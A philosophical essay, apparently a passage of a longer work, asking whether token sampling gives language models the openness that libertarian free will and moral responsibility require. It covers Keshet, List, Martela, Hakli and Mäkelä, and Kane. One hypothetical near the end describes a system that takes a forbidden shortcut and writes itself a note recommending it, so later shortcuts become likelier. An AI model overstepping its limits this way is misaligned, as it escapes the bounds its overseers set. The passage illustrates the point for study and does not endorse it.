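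Once the company has chosen the key, the prompt determines the whole reply, as long as the weights, settings and arithmetic stay the same. The company normally chooses the key before it knows what anyone will ask, so it determines the replies without selecting any of them. If it tried several keys on one prompt and kept the reply it liked best, it would be selecting the reply, just as if it had tried several seeds.

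Software can also leave the draws alone and choose among the finished replies. In the self-consistency method, described by Joshi and colleagues, it draws several solutions to a problem and returns the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If the draws are independent, each still has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but the majority answer will be right about 75 per cent of the time with 11 draws and about 98 per cent of the time with 101.

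A company can also rerun a question before the user sees anything, as Brown reran Smith's choice of eggs. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's replies to a question praise a certain product. If the company draws 50 replies for each user and shows one that praises the product whenever there is one, about 92 per cent of users will see the praise. Users who see only the chosen reply can't tell that the model praises the product in just 5 per cent of its replies.

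## Whether sampling gives a language model the openness that responsibility needs

A language model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same text. Few philosophers seem to think that this is the openness libertarians require, though it looks a little like it. Gudmunsen (2023) remarks in *Artificial Moral Agency* that the view that moral agency requires indeterminism is not popular, especially in machine ethics. The best-known arguments about AI and free will are either that a model could be free without sampling or that sampling wouldn't make it free.

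### Variation without authorship

Keshet argues that language models aren't responsible for what they write, however the software picks the tokens. He thinks only an agent that can commit itself to an act can be responsible for it. A man who deliberately deceives someone has taken a course he can later defend or disown, but a man who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure hasn't committed himself to anything.

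To make a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its acts as its own. Keshet illustrates the first condition with a thermometer that reads 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it isn't mistaken in the way a person is who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard. The reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. Keshet believes the same is true of a language model's output, because the model has learned statistical patterns in text and he sees no evidence that the text means anything to it.

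Sampling makes the output vary, but in Keshet's words "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". A thermometer that added a random error to every reading would be no closer to making a commitment. Libertarians can accept this because they consider indeterminism necessary but not sufficient for responsibility.

The case against models therefore depends on the claim that they have no thoughts or reasons of their own, and that claim would count equally against a model at temperature zero. Keshet says that even compatibilists should deny that models are free, because statistical correlations, not reasons, control what they write. But a correct account of how a system works at one level doesn't rule out reasons at another, since an account of a brain's neurons wouldn't mention reasons either. Keshet also points out that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep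 promises and defend breaking them in another, and says that it can't reconcile the two.

People can test whether a model can reconcile its answers. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave models moral dilemmas, then introduced personal relationships and social pressure, and reported that the models adjusted their judgments to new information and to inconsistencies in their own answers. Porter set the temperature to zero to exclude randomness, and concluded that the models had a functional form of the free will that compatibilists describe. Keshet would answer that a revised judgment on the screen is still not a commitment. He and Porter disagree about what models are, and their disagreement does not depend on sampling.

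### Alternatives at the level of the agent

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, requires three things of a free agent:

1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

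List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour assumes that it does. Political scientists explain a vote by assuming that the voter could have chosen any of several parties and compared them against her preferences. If we can adequately explain an AI system's behaviour only in the same way, we have reason to think that it has alternatives too. A chess computer fails this test because a fixed rule that maps each position to the next explains its play just as well.

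A system that runs on deterministic algorithms can have the open possibilities that List thinks free will depends on. Suppose a model is advising a user about a risky investment. If we describe the system completely, including its weights, the text, the seed and the arithmetic, only one reply can follow. If we describe only what it represents as true and what it is trying to achieve, a huge number of detailed states fit the description, and only some of them lead to a warning. The possibilities List means are the ones this less detailed description leaves open. A model could have them without sampling, because small differences between the detailed states can change the reply even at temperature zero.

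List also thinks that a free agent can be easy to predict. He always chooses a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, and friends who know his tastes can predict this, but the choice is still his. By the same reasoning, a model that gives a particular answer in 99.9 per cent of runs need not be less free than one that gives it in half of them.

In *Mechanical Choices* (2023), List calls his position compatibilist libertarianism. He agrees with libertarians that a free choice must be open until the agent makes it, but he applies this requirement to agents, not to the underlying physics. On this view the original Ernie also has alternatives, because a description of his beliefs and desires presumably leaves more than one act open, even though Diana has fixed everything down to the atoms. Anyone who thinks Diana's complete control takes away Ernie's freedom will want more than this kind of openness,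 both for Ernie and for a model whose operator has chosen the seed.

Sampling can also weaken the causal control that List requires. On his account, an intention makes the difference to an act if the agent wouldn't have acted that way without it, and would have acted that way with it in other similar circumstances. Suppose a model writes a plan to recommend the cheaper of two equally good drugs. If it then recommends that drug in 99 per cent of runs, the plan plausibly makes the difference. If someone raises the temperature until it does so in only 55 per cent of runs, the model recommends the more expensive drug almost half the time despite having written the same plan, so the random number makes the difference instead. Sampling weakens this control less if the random draw comes earlier and affects which plan the model writes.

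### Minecraft, drones and the source of a system's goals

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, tells ZME Science in *Does AI have free will?* that he was following the news about language models when it struck him that they met the three conditions. His paper *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, applies these conditions to two agents that run on language models: Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain what these agents do is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

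He calls this functional free will. He doesn't claim that either agent is conscious or has what he calls physical free will, which would require its intentions to alter physical chains of causes. We would explain Voyager's behaviour in the same way whether its random numbers came from a seeded generator or from the decay of radium, so a libertarian can't tell from Voyager's functional free will whether its choices are open in the sense that matters to her.

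Martela also says that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, warns against this. It argues that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without supervision. If we call that free will, developers can say that the system, not they, made the decision. Drawing on Kane, the critique holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, and a goal coded by a developer doesn't originate with the system. Strong free will would require the ability to revise ultimate goals in light of values. The critique ties this ability to consciousness and to emotions such as guilt and pride, which it says current systems lack.

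List doesn't give developers this excuse, though the worry about them is reasonable. He says free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent also needs the capacity for moral thought. The point about origins is more serious. Nobody chooses the goals she starts with, but people can form new ones through Kane's self-forming actions. So the critique's emphasis on revising goals is right, and a libertarian should ask whether anything sampling produces can bring about such a revision.

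### Robots with an engineered history

Other philosophers think the origin of an artificial agent's values is enough to rule out its responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that even a robot with every capacity that responsibility requires couldn't be responsible, because of how it got those capacities. They add that a robot that can't be a moral agent can't share responsibility for what it does together with people. Hakli has extended the argument to AI agents in general in a talk announced by FCAI, a Finnish research centre.

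In an earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä apply an idea of Mele's to a hypothetical robot that is conscious, has emotions and reflects critically on its values. Mele counts a value as compelled if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be stuck with it. He says that if a devil created an agent with such values already in place, they would be compelled even though the agent had no earlier self to override. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineers do much the same to robots. Letting a robot learn its values doesn't remove the problem, because it needs some aim before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, the aim comes from a rule that scores what the robot does, and other people supply that rule.

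A language model fits this description less well. The software that runs a finished model no longer uses the scoring rule, and nothing guarantees that the model's aims match that rule. But the model can't change its own weights while it is in use, so Hakli and Mäkelä could say that the dispositions it acquired in training are compelled.

They would probably say that chance in a robot's history makes no difference to its autonomy, since they accept Mele's view that compulsion needn't come from an agent. Suppose two copies of a model go through the same training with different seeds, and one turns out more cautious than the other. Nobody chose either result, but if neither copy can shed its disposition, both dispositions are still compelled. Chance would help only if it gave a copy the means to change its values, and the copy's autonomy would then come from those means, however it got them.

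This makes it harder for Hakli and Mäkelä to separate robots from people. Children don't choose their temperaments or their first desires, and some of these last for life. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of determination matters, and that a robot's engineering is too close to manipulation. But if the source of compulsion needn't be an agent, people aren't free of it just because nobody engineered them. An example from the same paper offers a better contrast. A soldier's son takes on his father's values and kills for a living, then goes through a crisis, gives up nearly all of those values and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could do this. If one could, their objection would be much weaker.

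Gudmunsen thinks a designed agent can sometimes be autonomous. On his definition, an agent is designed if a designer gave it a function that explains much of its behaviour. A scientist who alters a gene so that a child will resist cancer hasn't designed the child, because the alteration explains very little of what the child will do. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising candidates for moral agency are artificial organisms that evolve. Evolution depends on random variation, but he doesn't think this is enough to prevent design. He counts dogs as designed, though perhaps only barely, because breeders selected among the variants that turned up.

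### Whether anything is open when the software draws a token

If a pseudo-random generator supplies the numbers, the seed fixes every draw before the model starts its reply. A libertarian should say that such a model has no more alternatives than the Ernie whose seed Diana never looked at.

This is an ordinary engineering choice, however, and an operator can take a fresh number from physical noise for every token. The remaining question is how often the draw could change anything important. According to *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025), many language models switch between random patterns and deterministic ones, where the input settles the choice, although people commonly assume that the models' decisions are random. Kane could accept this, since he needs only occasional undetermined choices, but those choices would have to be important. If a model words its refusal differently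 in every run but always refuses, the randomness matters no more than it did when Dennett's shopper chose among identical cans of soup.

### Whether the draw belongs to the agent

The software that makes the draw is separate from the weights, can serve many different models, and often lets the user set the temperature. The draw therefore looks like something attached to the agent from outside, much as Turing's builder might connect a machine to a roulette wheel. A test in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) is consistent with this. When asked to estimate its own sampling temperature, Google's Gemini usually answered wrongly that it had none, and in some replies it confused the setting with body temperature.

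This kind of ignorance proves little, because people don't know about the noise in their own neurons either. List holds that if an AI system has free will, that free will belongs to the whole system that makes choices and not to the computer underneath, just as free will belongs to a person and not to her brain. This gives a reason to count the sampler as part of the agent, because the system can't write a reply without some rule for picking tokens. But the rule needn't be random, since always taking the token with the highest score also produces a reply. One could therefore remove the randomness and still have a complete agent.

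Users currently set the temperature for a whole task. *The Free Will Equation* (2025), a speculative paper, proposes making the randomness more internal to the model by having it raise its own temperature when a prompt is ambiguous or new and lower it when the task calls for precision. Such a model would control how open its choices were, as Alice does when her brain suppresses some of its noise, but it still wouldn't control which token was sampled.

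Putting the randomness inside the agent doesn't make a choice hers, since the device that scrambled Clara's decision was inside her head too. Libertarians appealed to her reasons instead, so whether a model has reasons that affect the draw matters more than where the randomness is.

### Whether reasons shape the odds

Suppose a man selling a car asks a model whether he must tell the buyer about its faulty brakes, and the answer is yes in 60 per cent of runs. He then mentions that the buyer has small children, and the figure rises to 95 per cent. The draw is random in both cases, but the odds have moved in the direction a good reason would move them. In this respect sampling is unlike a coin toss and resembles choice as O'Connor describes it, with reasons structuring an agent's propensities to choose.

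Keshet would say that the odds moved because of correlations in the training text, and that the model doesn't recognise the children's safety as a reason. Someone who disagrees can test how the odds respond to other details and in other cases. If the buyer's hair colour shifts them as much as his children do, the model isn't responding to reasons. If the odds shift appropriately in many unfamiliar cases, the model is at least responding to reasons in the way compatibilists such as Fischer require. But Keshet requires that the reasons mean something to the model, and this evidence can't show that they do.

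Kane wants a closer connection between the indeterminism and the agent's motives. In his example, the businesswoman's conflict itself creates the noise that leaves her choice undetermined. A language model's random numbers have nothing to do with any conflict, because the software draws them the same way whether the choice is between a comma and a full stop or between a yes and a no. One can reply that the draw still has its greatest effect when the leading options are nearly equal, which is also when the system's reasons are most evenly balanced, even though the balance doesn't cause the randomness. If "yes" has a probability of 0.99, the random number hardly ever matters, but if it has a probability of 0.5, the number determines the answer.

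But two tokens with similar scores are not two efforts like the businesswoman's. A defender of the model would have to find something in it that functions as trying to say yes and trying to say no. Otherwise Moore's luck objection applies to the draw, and the answer Kane and Lemos give in the businesswoman's case is not available.

### Chance in a written chain of reasoning

Reasoning models offer more for the libertarian to work with, because they write out considerations before they answer. Suppose a woman asks one whether to take a job abroad. There is a 30 per cent chance that the draws lead it to mention her elderly mother. If it does, it advises her to stay in 90 per cent of runs, and otherwise in 20 per cent. The overall chance that it advises her to stay is

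0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41,

or 41 per cent. As with Dennett's Jones, chance affects which considerations come up, and the answer then depends on them. Unlike Jones, the model can also give either answer when exactly the same considerations are on the page, which is closer to what Kane demands.

The comparison with deliberation is weakest when separate software chooses among several lines of reasoning, as in self-consistency. Joshi and colleagues also describe Tree-of-Thought, which explores several sampled lines of reasoning through a structured search. Keshet objects that a system that picks the most frequent explanation doesn't understand the candidates as competing reasons or endorse the one it picks. This objection is convincing when a program merely counts answers, because it can do that without weighing the reasons for them.

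The objection is less obviously right within a single chain of reasoning. The model may write that its advice so far ignores the mother and then change its conclusion. This kind of correction also made it hard to compare McCall and Lowe's Jane to someone tossing a coin. Keshet thinks that the model only simulates such correction. It would be a simulation in a stronger sense if the written steps didn't affect the answer at all. One could test this by deleting the sentence about the mother and seeing whether the advice changes. If it does, the sampled text has done some of what a chance thought does for Jones, and the dispute with Keshet is again about understanding.

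### Whether a draw can shape later character

A self-forming action helps shape who the agent becomes. Each token influences the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. The model is then like the Ernie whose dispositions never change, and whose first nineteen thefts had no influence on his twentieth.

Many systems also keep notes between tasks. Suppose a draw with a 10 per cent chance leads a system to take a forbidden shortcut, the shortcut works, and the system writes itself a note recommending it. When it reads the note before later tasks, the chance of another shortcut rises to 30 per cent. The random draw has then had a lasting effect on the system's behaviour, through a note it wrote itself. One can object that the note is only a diary, which anyone could delete, and that the tendency to follow notes comes from the fixed weights. But a person's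 memories also shape her character. If the businesswoman stops to help, remembering it later may make her more helpful, and this effect also depends on tendencies she already had. Stored memory is probably the closest thing to self-formation in a system whose weights don't change.

When a model is trained further by reinforcement learning, a sampled reply can change its weights and so have a lasting effect on its dispositions. Keshet leaves out reinforcement learning when he says that training doesn't use sampling. This effect helps a defender of the model, but Keshet's main argument still holds, because a reply that changes the weights may still not express a commitment.

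But the developer's scoring determines which replies the training reinforces. Suppose a developer rewards honest replies and trains two copies of a model with different seeds. One copy happens to draw more honest replies at first and improves faster, but with enough training both should become honest. The scoring largely determines what the copies become, although chance affects how they get there. Brown had the same kind of power over Smith when he erased her generous choices and let her selfish ones shape her. Like one of Gudmunsen's dog breeders, the developer works with random variation and keeps the results they want.

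Chance has more influence over traits the developer has no preference about. A simple analogy is an urn with one red ball, for a formal style, and one blue ball, for a chatty one. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Real training is more complicated, but if it reinforced both styles equally whenever they came up, two copies of a model could end up with different styles in a similar way. The developer wouldn't have chosen either copy's style, and neither copy would have chosen its own for a reason, so this isn't what Kane means by forming oneself.

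Parents also decide what to praise, as a defender can point out, but the soldier's son could judge his father's standards and reject them, whereas a model in training ordinarily has no influence over how its replies are scored. If a system scored its own replies by standards that it could revise for reasons, and an undetermined choice sometimes led to a revision, much of the complaint about origins that the critique of List takes from Kane would no longer apply.

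### A quantum source in place of the seed

Now suppose the operator discards the seed, and the software takes each random number from a quantum measurement when it needs one. If the numbers are as evenly spread as before, each reply is exactly as likely as it was, and no user could tell the difference. But if the usual understanding of quantum mechanics is right, nothing settles which token comes next until the measurement.

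Drawing the random numbers from a quantum source would change nothing for Keshet, because the model would be no more the author of its replies than before, or for List, who says that we shouldn't expect a free system to have indeterministic algorithms. Martela's functional free will doesn't depend on where the numbers come from, and a quantum source wouldn't supply physical free will, because the system's intentions don't affect the result of the measurement. Hakli and Mäkelä could point out that the model's values are the same and came from the same engineers.

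Zamora Bonilla (2025), in *The place of choice and norms in a world of inevitable events*, allows that some events may be random, but argues that our choices couldn't have been different given everything that didn't depend on us, including random events. On this view, quantum events don't help, because the measurement is no more up to the system than the weights or the prompt. A libertarian will resist this argument for people, because an undetermined event in a woman's brain might be her act of choosing rather than something that happens to her before she chooses.

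The quantum device measures a number such as 0.70, and the software then looks up the token that corresponds to it. The same number could lead one reply to recommend a cat and another to say no to a man with faulty brakes. Because the measurement contains nothing about cats or brakes, it can hardly be the act of choosing what to say in either reply. If engineers instead built the quantum noise into the network, so that conflicting considerations made the token scores fluctuate, the result would be closer to Kane's account of the businesswoman.

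Kane would say that the quantum source gives the system more than one possible future, but that the system still needs competing efforts and a way for its choices to reshape its aims. An agent-causal libertarian such as O'Connor would look for an agent that settles which token comes next, and the measurement doesn't provide one. The luck objection also becomes more pressing. Someone who knew enough could explain why a model sampled with a seed gave bad advice in one run and good advice in the next, but no such explanation exists when the source is quantum.

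The source of the random numbers matters most to someone who objects to a maker's control. With a quantum source, unlike a seeded generator, an operator can't select a reply by trying out seeds, so if the model slanders somebody in its first reply, nobody selected the slander. The operator could still run the model repeatedly and publish only the slander, or train it until slander was almost certain. In ordinary use nobody selects the seed anyway, so a quantum source doesn't change the maker's influence. A developer who releases a model knowing that one reply in a thousand is dangerous should expect about a thousand dangerous replies in a million with either source.
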